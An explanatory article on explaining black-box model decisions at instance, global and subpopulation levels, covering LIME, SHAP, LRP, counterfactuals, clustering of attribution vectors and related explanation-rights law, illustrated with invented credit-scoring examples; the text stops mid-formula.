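# Explaining single decisions and groups of decisions made by black-box models

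## Three levels at which a model's decisions can be explained

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is machine-learning research that tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. A trained model is a function fitted to data that takes an input, such as a loan application, a photograph or a paragraph of text, and returns an output, such as a probability of default or a label. Many accurate models are black boxes, which means people cannot readily follow how they get from input to output. Researchers can explain a single decision, the model as a whole, or a group of decisions that the model makes for similar reasons. Most work has gone into the first two. Explaining groups is useful because an explanation of one decision may apply only to that case, and an average over all cases may not describe any of them.

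### What counts as a black box

The term "black box" has more than one sense. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) calls a predictor a black box if people cannot understand its reasoning and its output gives no clue to why it was produced. A bank can own a neural network, have access to every number inside it, and still have a black box in this sense. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) also includes proprietary models, which outsiders cannot inspect however simple they are.

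Auditors use the same words for levels of access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), a person with black-box access can only query the system with chosen inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as some activations (the numbers that units inside a network produce for a given input). White-box access gives a full view, including the weights and the gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input or an internal number changes. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, defines grey-box access differently. Its typical grey-box investigator is a company that has the logs and prompts of a system it deploys but no access to the underlying model's internals.

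Research on explanation mostly uses "black box" in the first sense, to mean a model that people cannot understand, whether or not they can inspect its internals. The term therefore covers work with both methods that only query the model and methods that read its gradients or activations. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) calls the query-only methods model-agnostic and the others model-specific.

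Explanations of black boxes are usually post hoc. *GLEAMS* (2024) describes this as a second step, in which someone produces explanations from a model that developers have already trained. The alternative is to train a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree.

A post hoc explanation describes the model, which may be wrong about the world. *VINE* (Britton, 2019) recounts a well-known case in which a rule-based model trained to predict pneumonia risk treated asthma as a protective factor. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but doctors knew this and treated asthmatic patients aggressively, so those patients did better in the records. "Asthma lowered the predicted risk" would be a correct explanation of such a model but bad guidance for treating patients.

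### The attribution vector

Explanations can be rules, similar past cases, or small changes that would have altered the output. A list of numbers is the most convenient form for comparing many decisions at once. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines such a list exactly. Let F be a network that takes n input features and returns a number between 0 and 1. Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be the input and x′ a baseline, which is a neutral reference input such as an all-black picture for an image classifier. The attribution of the prediction at x, relative to x′, is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to F(x).

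The definition doesn't specify how to calculate a contribution, and methods differ in how they do it. Under the definition, a contribution is always relative to a reference case. "Debt added 0.40" means 0.40 more than the reference case, and a different reference case can give a different number.

Stacking these vectors for many decisions gives the attribution matrix, which has one row per decision and one column per feature. Each row explains one decision. Averaging each column is a common way to summarise the whole model. An analyst can also group similar rows and summarise each group separately.

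### One decision, all decisions, and groups in between

An instance-level explanation describes why the model gave a particular output for a particular input. Rejected loan applicants want this kind of explanation because they care about their own case. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of explanation methods for language models, puts physicians in the same position, along with developers investigating an odd edge case.

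A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all its inputs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) gives the example of ranking the tissue features that consistently influence a tumour classifier, which helps a laboratory check whether the classifier relies on clinically relevant features across its patients.

A subpopulation-level explanation covers a group of instances that the model decides for similar reasons. The analyst has to find out which decisions belong together and what reason they share.

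Britton illustrates the gap between the levels with a model that predicts daily use of a bicycle-sharing scheme. The global explanation is that warm weather raises ridership, but this hides the fact that temperature may be irrelevant on days of pouring rain. A local explanation might be that one day's temperature of 75°F added 60 riders over the average, but an analyst couldn't tell from this how temperature matters on any other day. An explanation between these levels might be that temperature raises ridership on weekends but plays less of a role on weekdays. *Effector* (2024), a software package for such analyses, addresses the same problem in curves that plot a model's average output against one feature, which can hide quite different local behaviour when features interact.

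Britton points out that nobody could realistically debug a model by reading explanations for 10 random records out of 100,000. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviews 15 studies in which people used explanations to correct language-processing models. Most of the studies used local explanations, which take a lot of reading. Global explanations were quicker to inspect but coarse, and one framework that relied on them worked better on a conspicuous fault (gender bias in detecting abusive language) than on a subtler one (a shift between product types in a review classifier). Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggested explaining groups of predictions instead, and knew of no study in their area that had tried it.

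### Six applicants with the same score

In an invented example, a credit model with two features gives six applicants the same score, a 0.70 probability of default. The baseline is 0.30, so the explanation for each applicant must account for a difference of 0.40. The bank treats any score above 0.50 as a prediction of default.

| Applicant | Age | Score | Attribution to debt | Attribution to credit history | Later defaulted |
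|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 0.70 | +0.40 | 0 | yes |
| B | 24 | 0.70 | +0.40 | 0 | yes |
| C | 41 | 0.70 | +0.40 | 0 | yes |
| D | 23 | 0.70 | 0 | +0.40 | no |
| E | 38 | 0.70 | 0 | +0.40 | no |
| F | 52 | 0.70 | 0 | +0.40 | no |

The average attribution is +0.20 for both debt and credit history, but none of the six applicants has these attributions. A different model that added 0.20 for each feature, for every applicant, would produce the same average. Applicant A's explanation alone is no better a guide to the model, because it suggests that credit history does not matter.

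The same is true of accuracy. The model predicts six defaults and three happen, so it is right 50% of the time. But it is right for every applicant whose score came from debt and wrong for every applicant whose score came from credit history. An analyst who sees only the overall figure might decide to retrain the whole model, while one who sees the accuracy for each explanation would start by asking what has gone wrong with credit history. Six applicants are too few to show much about a real model, but averaging would obscure the same difference in a sample of six thousand.

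### Three ways to form a group

An analyst can group decisions by shared inputs, by shared errors or by shared explanations, and the table shows that these need not agree.

Decisions can be grouped by their inputs. The applicants under 25, for example, are A, B and D. A bank may want to look at them together, perhaps to check how it treats young people, but the group mixes both of the model's reasons, and its average attribution (about +0.27 for debt and +0.13 for history) again matches none of them. Britton's reservation about subsets that users pick by hand is that they may not be the ones the model treats differently. Sometimes, though, the question is about a group defined by its inputs. In *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer*, Cavus, Stańdo and Biecek (2023) study models that estimate the chance that a shot becomes a goal, and they average the attributions over all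 the shots of one player or team. A coach wants to know about that player, whether or not the model treats the player's shots alike.

Grouping by errors gives D, E and F, which matches one of the explanation groups only by chance. If C had repaid and F had defaulted, accuracy would still be 50%, but the errors would be C, D and E, one due to debt and two to credit history. The attributions would not change, because the score does not depend on whether a loan is later repaid. Whether the errors in a group share a cause therefore has to be established separately.

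In *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations*, Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017) group instances whose explanations name the same set of features. In earlier work, they had grouped instances by the model's score, but they dropped this approach because the groups mostly reflected the structure of the data set and not how the model made its decisions. Grouping by score would put all six applicants in a single group.

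In *SUBPLEX*, Chan, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built a larger version of the six-applicant example. They generated 10,000 points with two features. Only feature A separated the two classes in the first half of the data, and only feature B did so in the second. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, reached 99.95% accuracy on held-out points. They then computed an attribution vector for each point, and the feature that separated the classes in each half received the higher values. Explanations can therefore recover groups of this kind. However, feature A runs from 0 to 2 in the first half and from 2 to 3 in the second, so sorting the points by their inputs would also have found the two halves.

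*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) constructs a case where the two differ. Its function takes six independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The output is X₁ + X₂ when X₆ is zero or below, and X₃ + X₄ when X₆ is above zero. Because the inputs are spread evenly, nothing in their distribution shows that they should be split on X₆.

Amoukou and Brunel instead described each point by its features' importance scores, where a feature's score is the squared change in the prediction when that feature is left out. The average scores are (⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0, ⅓) in the first regime and (0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, 0, ⅓) in the second, which makes the regimes easy to tell apart. The researchers clustered the points once by importance scores and once by input values, then trained a decision tree to predict each set of clusters. The tree for the importance-based clusters split first on the sign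 of X₆, while the tree for the input-based clusters split on features unrelated to the switch between regimes. Importance scores also varied less within the importance-based clusters, with an average variance of 0.002, compared with 0.012 for the input-based clusters.

The advantage of grouping by importance rather than by input depends on the function. Amoukou and Brunel used each group's average importance to identify the features that affect the output for its members. On this function, they were right 97% of the time with importance-based groups and 89% with input-based ones. On a harder function, which multiplies features together, the figures were 67% and 65%.

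They also give a case where grouping by importance fails. Let the output be X₂ when X₁ is zero or above, and −X₂ when X₁ is negative. The model does opposite things in the two regimes, but squaring removes the sign, so both features get the importance X₂² in both regimes. No clustering algorithm can separate the regimes using importance alone, but adding the signed change to the description makes it possible. Two decisions can therefore look alike only because the chosen explanation leaves out what distinguishes them.

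### The words for the levels

In 2017, Krause and colleagues used the term "instance-level explanations" for measures of which features mattered to a single case, computed without access to the model's internal logic. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) treats "instance explanation" and "local explanation" as synonyms, and "local" is now more common.

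The middle level has never had a settled name. In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) objected that most global attributions reduce a network's decisions to a single set of features. They proposed one attribution per "subpopulation", along with the share of cases that each explains best. The following year, Chan and colleagues used "subpopulation-level" alongside "instance-level". Enrico Bertini of New York University co-wrote both that paper and the one by Krause and colleagues, which may be why the two terms pair well.

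Britton introduced "regional explanations" as a new category. *GRANITE* (2026) formalizes the idea by dividing the input space into non-overlapping regions that together cover it, then computing the explanation in each region with reference data from that region only. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) notes that some researchers use "cohort" instead of "regional", and *fmeffects* (2023) gives "semi-global" as another synonym. Cavus and colleagues trace the term "glocal" to GLocalX, a method that merges similar local explanations step by step into a global one, but they use it for the explanation of any chosen set of observations. State and colleagues prefer "group explanations", which they apply to similar instances that share both a prediction and an explanation.

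These terms do not correspond to particular ways of forming a group. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) assigns the same middle level to a set of false positives, which is defined by errors, and a cluster of examples with some fixed features, which is defined by inputs. Not everyone accepts that there is a middle level. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) counts an explanation for a group of examples as local. *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* (Stiglic, Kocbek and colleagues, 2020) classifies a subgroup's explanation by how it is produced. The explanation is global if the analyst treats the subgroup as a small population of its own, and local if the analyst explains each member separately and then pools the results.

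## How a single decision is explained, and what one explanation leaves out

An analyst has to compute explanations one at a time before grouping them, and whatever a method leaves out of a single explanation will also be missing from the group. Four methods recur in this field, and they differ in what the analyst must supply and what they return.

| Method | What the analyst supplies | What the method returns |
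|---|---|---|
| Local surrogate (LIME) | The input, a way to query the model, a measure of similarity | A short list of weighted features that holds near this input |
| Shapley-value attribution (SHAP) | The input, a way to query the model, background data | One attribution per feature; together they add up to the output minus a baseline |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | The input, plus the network's weights and activations | One score per input value, such as a pixel; together they add up to the output |
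| Counterfactual | The input, the output wanted instead, a measure of how big a change is | An altered input that gets the wanted output |

### LIME: a simple model near one input

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It explains a decision with a surrogate, which is a simple model that imitates a complex one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the observation that a black box may be far too complicated for a simple model to imitate everywhere, yet close to a straight line in the neighbourhood of one input. For a text classifier, the procedure goes like this:

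1. Rewrite the text as a row of ones, one for each word it contains. (For an image, use patches of similar neighbouring pixels.)
2. Make several thousand altered copies by deleting random words, and ask the model for its output on each copy.
3. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance.
4. Choose at most K words and fit a linear model to the weighted copies. The coefficients of those K words are the explanation.

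Explaining one decision by a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 copies. Explaining one image's classification by Inception, a large image classifier from Google, took about ten minutes.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a model that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The model classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. But LIME's explanation of its prediction for one message gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The word was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the available data but has no valid link to it.

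An analyst can use the same altered copies to check a surrogate's fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match the model's. Fidelity will be poor if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. The choice of features can also rule out the correct explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Switching patches of the picture on and off can't reveal that the label depends on the overall tint.

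Faithfulness, or how well an explanation reflects what the model used, is harder to check because people usually don't know what the model used. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore tested LIME on models they could read, each of which used at most ten features for any one review. LIME recovered over 90% of those features on average.

### SHAP: dividing the difference from a baseline

SHAP starts from the model's average output, which is the best guess about an applicant when none of the features are known. It then reveals the features one at a time and records how much the expected output moves at each step. The order matters, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the formula from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together:

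φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here F is the set of all features, S is any subset that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The attributions always satisfy

baseline + φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x).

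Suppose a seventh applicant, G, applies to the invented bank from the previous section and also scores 0.70, against a baseline of 0.30. The expected score is 0.50 if only G's debt is known and 0.40 if only G's credit history is known. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Debt adds | Credit history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 |
| Credit history first | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
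| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The two attributions add up to 0.40, as they must. But on their own, debt adds only 0.20 and credit history only 0.10. The remaining 0.10 comes from having both problems at once, and SHAP splits it evenly between them. Another model might add 0.25 for debt and 0.15 for history, with no interaction, and G's attributions would be the same. For this reason, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, proposed a fuller explanation of each decision, a matrix with entries for every pair of features.

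Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of additive attributions, the Shapley values, meets three conditions. The attributions must add up to the output, absent features must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's usual weights break at least one of these conditions. They worked out which weights make LIME's regression return Shapley values, and called the result Kernel SHAP.

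But the proof doesn't specify how to compute v(S), so the same feature can get different attributions that are both called SHAP values. Suppose income is correlated with debt, but the model doesn't use income. If v(S) accounts for correlations, learning an applicant's income changes the expected score, so income can get a nonzero attribution. If the analyst treats the features as independent, a common simplification, income gets zero.

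The other difficulty is computing time. Twenty features have over a million subsets, so most implementations use only a sample of them, which makes the attributions slightly noisy. Lundberg and colleagues found an exact and much faster algorithm for models built from decision trees. They estimated that sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time to produce low-noise values for one data set of kidney patients. A little noise may not matter to someone reading a single explanation, but it matters more when an analyst looks for similar rows in an attribution matrix, because each row has its own noise.

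### Layer-wise relevance propagation: tracing the output back

LRP needs access to the network's internals. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output as an amount of "relevance" to hand back, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each unit passes its relevance to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

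Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i times the weight of its connection to unit j. If a unit has relevance 3 and its inputs contributed 4, 3 and −1, it passes back 2, 1.5 and −0.5. The total stays at 3, and the same holds across every layer, so the pixel scores add up to the network's output. People usually view the scores as a heatmap. Positive scores are evidence for the class and negative ones are evidence against it. The method works on text too: in *What is relevant in a text document?*, each input variable gets a score for every possible class.

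Checking that relevance scores add up to the model's output is a weak test of an explanation. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that passes the test but gives every input the same sign as the output, so no pixel can count against the decision. They define LRP as a set of constraints that several different rules can satisfy. LRP measures contributions from an output of zero, where the classifier is most uncertain, while SHAP measures them from the average output. This difference in reference point is one of several reasons why attribution methods can disagree about the same decision.

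Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used LRP to compare a neural network with an image classifier based on an older technique called Fisher vectors. Both did very well on a standard set of 9,963 photographs. On a picture of a horse, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was mostly on a tag in the lower left corner that named the source of the photograph.

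### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the outcome

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to an input that would have changed the model's output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving these to people affected by automated decisions, to help them understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. A common way to find one is to search for the altered input x′ that minimises

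λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises missing the wanted output y′, the second penalises moving far from the original input x, and λ sets the balance between them. (Another approach deletes features until the decision flips.)

Say applicant G owes €20,000 and has missed three payments. The bank might find that G's score would have dropped below 0.50 with either a debt of €13,000 or only one missed payment. Whoever defines the distance d has to decide how many euros of debt equal one missed payment, and that choice determines which change counts as smaller. Each counterfactual also assumes that everything else stays the same. If G pays off €7,000 by emptying a savings account, and the model uses savings as an input, the score may not drop below 0.50.

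*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) explains that, for images, people compare the altered picture with the original to see which features mattered. The search for an altered picture has to be constrained, because pixel changes that nobody can see are often enough to flip an image classifier's decision. Counterfactuals are harder to compare in a table than attributions, although researchers have looked for single changes that work for a whole group.

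### What one explanation is good for

A single explanation is enough for someone who only wants to understand a single case. For example, when Inception labelled an acoustic guitar as an electric one, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME and found that the fretboard was the part of the picture responsible, which makes the mistake fairly sensible.

One explanation can also make a vague suspicion testable. After the heatmap highlighted the source tag, Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures. The Fisher-vector classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened considerably, while the neural network's output hardly changed. They then pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, and the Fisher-vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmap that the classifier relied on the tag.

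Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations would help people spot a classifier's shortcut. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed 27 people ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. Before seeing the explanations, 10 people trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. However, the ten pictures included a husky in snow and a wolf without it, both of which the classifier got wrong. The participants didn't have to find those pictures among thousands of ordinary ones, which may be the harder part in practice.

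### What the law gives an affected person

People who have been refused a loan may be able to use an explanation to show that the bank made a mistake. The law gives them some help, which varies by place and by type of decision.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in the European Union since May 2018. Its Article 22 covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where such decisions are allowed, the person can usually contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether that included an explanation of the individual decision. In February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer refused a mobile-phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible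 account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Giving the customer a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, headed *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, goes further in one respect because it covers decisions based on a system's output even if a human makes the final decision. An affected person can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right is limited to most of the uses listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III. These include checking people's creditworthiness, as the leasing trade association Leaseurope points out.

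It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act's article on *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* sets a general start date of 2 August 2026 and lists no exception for Article 86, so under that article the right already applies. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the postponed rules include the ones that classify a system as high-risk. A bank could argue that until December 2027 it has no "high-risk" system for Article 86 to apply to, and the amended text doesn't resolve the question.

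In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, apply to credit decisions whether a person or a model makes them. A lender that turns someone down must generally send an adverse-action notice within 30 days. The lender must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. A lender could use an attribution vector to report the features that pushed the application most towards refusal, but their ranking can change with the baseline. For example, an applicant's debt might be ordinary compared with all applicants but high compared with those the lender approved.

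These rights all concern the decision made about the person. None of them entitles applicant G to know how many other people the bank turned down for the same reason.

### How common is the reason?

An analyst could check whether a model relies on a shortcut by explaining a random sample of its decisions and reading the results. If the model uses the shortcut in a share p of its decisions, the chance that the shortcut appears in none of n random explanations is (1 − p)ⁿ.

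| Share of decisions driven by the shortcut | Chance that ten explanations all miss it | Explanations needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

These odds are reasonable for a common shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tag in about a fifth of the horse pictures, so someone who looked at ten random horse pictures would have had roughly an 89% chance of seeing it. Someone who sampled from all 20 kinds of object in the data set would have needed far more pictures. People are more likely to miss rare shortcuts, because few will read 300 explanations to have a good chance of seeing one.

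An analyst who sees the shortcut once can tell very little about how common it is. If two explanations out of ten involve the shortcut, the 95% confidence interval for its true share runs from about 3% to 56%. The analyst would have to read about 250 explanations to estimate a share of 20% to within five percentage points.

This all assumes that people recognise a shortcut when they see it. If they notice it only half the time, the chance of missing a 20% shortcut in ten explanations rises from 11% to 35%. Some shortcuts are even harder to notice. The neural network in Lapuschkin and colleagues' study, the one that relied on the horse and rider, also had a shortcut. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the edges to make pictures square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The researchers missed this when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand, and found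 it only after a computer had grouped the heatmaps.

### Choosing which explanations to read

Ribeiro and colleagues handled the problem of too many explanations differently, by choosing a few good ones. Their method, submodular pick, looks for B decisions whose explanations together cover as many of the important features as possible, where B is the number of explanations a person is willing to read.

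It starts by running LIME on every decision and storing the size of each weight, without its sign, in an attribution matrix W. Each feature j then gets an importance score

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ),

and the coverage of a set of decisions V is the total importance of all the features that appear in at least one of their explanations:

c(V) = Σⱼ Iⱼ × [1 if Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some i in V, otherwise 0].

Finding the best set is computationally hard, so the method picks one decision at a time, always taking the one that adds the most coverage. "Submodular" refers to diminishing returns, meaning that a decision adds less coverage when earlier picks have covered more features. This property guarantees that the method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

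The submodular picks do seem to help people choose between classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people recruited online to choose between the original newsgroup classifier and a version trained after removing many of the words that wouldn't generalise. The original was more accurate on the standard test (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on new web pages about religion (57.3% against 69.0%). Each person saw at most six explanations with at most six words in each. Most chose the version that was more accurate on the new pages even when the explanations were picked at random, but people who saw the submodular picks did considerably better.

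Submodular pick selects explanations that cover the important features, but the selection doesn't show how common each reason is. Suppose a bank explains 1,000 refusals, each with a single reason of weight 1. Debt accounts for 790 of them, credit history for 200 and postcode for 10. The importance scores are √790 ≈ 28, √200 ≈ 14 and √10 ≈ 3. With a budget of three explanations, submodular pick returns one refusal for each reason. It would return the same kind of set if the reasons were split 340, 330 and 330. The analyst learns that postcode matters to some decisions, which ten random explanations would miss about 90% of the time. But the analyst can't tell whether postcode affected ten people or several hundred. With a budget of two, postcode wouldn't appear.

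The importance scores don't separate how often a feature matters from how much it matters. A feature with a weight of 0.8 in 10 decisions gets the same score as one with a weight of 0.1 in 80. Coverage also ignores direction and combinations. Once the analyst has seen a case where a long credit history lowered the risk, a case where it raised the risk adds no coverage. A case where debt and credit history acted together also adds none if each has already appeared alone. The method needs an extra step before it can be used on images, because a patch in one picture has no obvious counterpart in another.

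Submodular pick has to explain every decision before it can choose which explanations to show, so it has already computed the ones it leaves out. At ten minutes an image, explaining 10,000 pictures would take about 69 days of computing. Faster methods make it more realistic to explain every decision and keep all the results. Lundberg and colleagues did this with a model of mortality risk in a data set of 14,407 people, and found risk factors that were rare but had a large effect on the people who had them. Such a factor would look minor in an average of its attributions over everyone.

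Even with a full attribution matrix, an analyst may have to decide how to group decisions before counting how many share each reason. Counting is easy for the 1,000 refusals because each has exactly one reason. Applicant G, with 0.25 from debt and 0.15 from credit history, is harder to place. The analyst could put G with the applicants refused over debt or in a separate group of people with both problems, and the count depends on that choice.

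## Grouping decisions by the similarity of their explanations

An analyst could assign applicant G to a group by hand, but not thousands of applicants. The usual solution is a clustering algorithm, which divides items into groups whose members are close together by some measure of distance. Here the items are the rows of the attribution matrix, so a cluster is a set of decisions with similar explanations. The analyst makes several choices in clustering, and different choices can produce different groups from the same matrix.

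### From attribution matrix to clusters

The procedure usually goes like this:

1. Explain every decision with the same method and the same baseline, and stack the attribution vectors into a matrix.
2. Decide whether to rescale the matrix. Dividing each row by its length, for example, keeps the proportions between reasons but discards their overall strength.
3. Choose a distance, which defines what it means for two explanations to be similar.
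4. If there are many columns, replace them with a few combinations that preserve most of the differences between rows.
5. Run a clustering algorithm.
6. Choose the number of clusters, or the settings that determine it.
7. Summarise each cluster by its size, its average attributions and the typical inputs of its members.

Four clustering algorithms come up repeatedly in this work:

| Algorithm | How it forms clusters | What sets the number of clusters |
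|---|---|---|
| k-means | Assigns each row to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its rows, and repeats | The analyst chooses k in advance |
| Hierarchical clustering | Starts with every row on its own and keeps merging the two closest groups | The analyst decides where to stop merging |
| HDBSCAN | Looks for regions where rows are densely packed and leaves stray rows out | The density of the data, plus settings such as the smallest cluster allowed |
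| Spectral clustering | Links each row to its nearest neighbours and cuts the resulting network where links are few | The analyst, often with the help of a calculation described below |

If the bank runs k-means with two clusters, every applicant with mixed reasons, such as G, ends up under either debt or credit history. With three, these applicants may get their own cluster. K-means returns however many clusters the bank chooses, even when the explanations vary smoothly and have no natural groups.

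People often adjust the clusters that an algorithm produces. Chan and colleagues studied the notebooks of five data scientists working on credit scoring, and concluded that these clusters were only a starting point. Their tool, SUBPLEX, therefore lets users merge and split clusters to suit their question. This is useful, but the final groups may partly reflect what the analyst was looking for.

### Why cluster attributions instead of inputs

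Clustering is much older than explainable AI, and people normally run it on the inputs themselves. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, proposed running it on attributions and named this "supervised clustering". (The explanations come from a model trained on labelled data, which is what "supervised" means in machine learning.)

One advantage of comparing attributions instead of feature values is that attributions share a unit. Suppose two loan applicants differ by €5,000 of debt and three missed payments. If the bank records debt in euros, the differences are 5,000 and 3, so the applicants' similarity depends almost entirely on debt. If the bank records debt in thousands of euros, the differences are 5 and 3, and the clusters might change even though the applicants haven't. Attributions avoid this problem because +0.20 from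 debt and +0.20 from credit history both add 0.20 to the predicted probability of default.

Standardising each column so that every feature varies by about the same amount is common for inputs, but would be a mistake for attributions. If postcode moves scores by about 0.01 and debt moves them by about 0.20, standardising would make postcode count as much as debt. The shared unit also needs some care when it is log odds, which many classifiers use in place of probability, because the same change in log odds can produce different changes in probability. An increase of one unit raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises 95% only to 98%.

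The other advantage is that features which don't affect the model's output don't affect the clusters. *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2025) gives an example from a model that sorts patients into cognitively normal, mildly impaired and Alzheimer's. On a map of the raw data, the cognitively normal patients formed two separate groups, which differed in how many copies they had of a gene variant associated with Alzheimer's. Clustering the SHAP values put both groups in a single cluster, apparently because the variant had little effect on the model's output.

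SHAP values that account for correlations can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (Basu, 2020) gives the example of a lung cancer model that uses only genotype and chest pain. Genotype also affects whether people smoke, so an analyst who clusters the explanations might find a group of smokers even though the model doesn't use smoking.

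### Which explanations count as similar

Three more applicants to the invented bank show how much the distance matters. The baseline is still 0.30, and the bank predicts default for any score above 0.50.

| Applicant | Attribution to debt | Attribution to credit history | Score | Predicted to default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | +0.40 | 0 | 0.70 | yes |
| J | +0.10 | 0 | 0.40 | no |
| K | 0 | +0.10 | 0.40 | no |

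Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

| Pair | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| H and J | 0.30 | 1 |
| J and K | 0.14 | 0 |
| H and K | 0.41 | 0 |

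The closest pair by Euclidean distance is J and K, who have the same score for different reasons. Cosine similarity instead pairs H with J, because debt is the main reason in both cases, even though the outcomes differ. Someone looking for all the decisions that depend on debt would prefer to group by cosine similarity. Someone studying only refusals might want to keep H and J apart, since debt was enough to get H's application refused but not J's.

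Cosine similarity is unreliable when attributions are very small. Applicants with attributions of (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) both have scores almost exactly at the baseline, and their attributions may be only sampling noise, but cosine similarity treats them as having completely different reasons. One remedy is to set aside decisions with negligible attributions before clustering. An analyst who wants to use k-means, which works with Euclidean distance, can get much the same effect as cosine similarity by first dividing each row of attributions by its length. For rows of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is 2(1 − cos), so the two measures rank all pairs in the same order.

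Clusters don't need hard boundaries. *Clustered Calibration* (2025), which uses clusters of SHAP vectors to correct a model's probabilities, gives each decision a degree of membership in every cluster:

wₖ = exp(−dₖ²) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ²),

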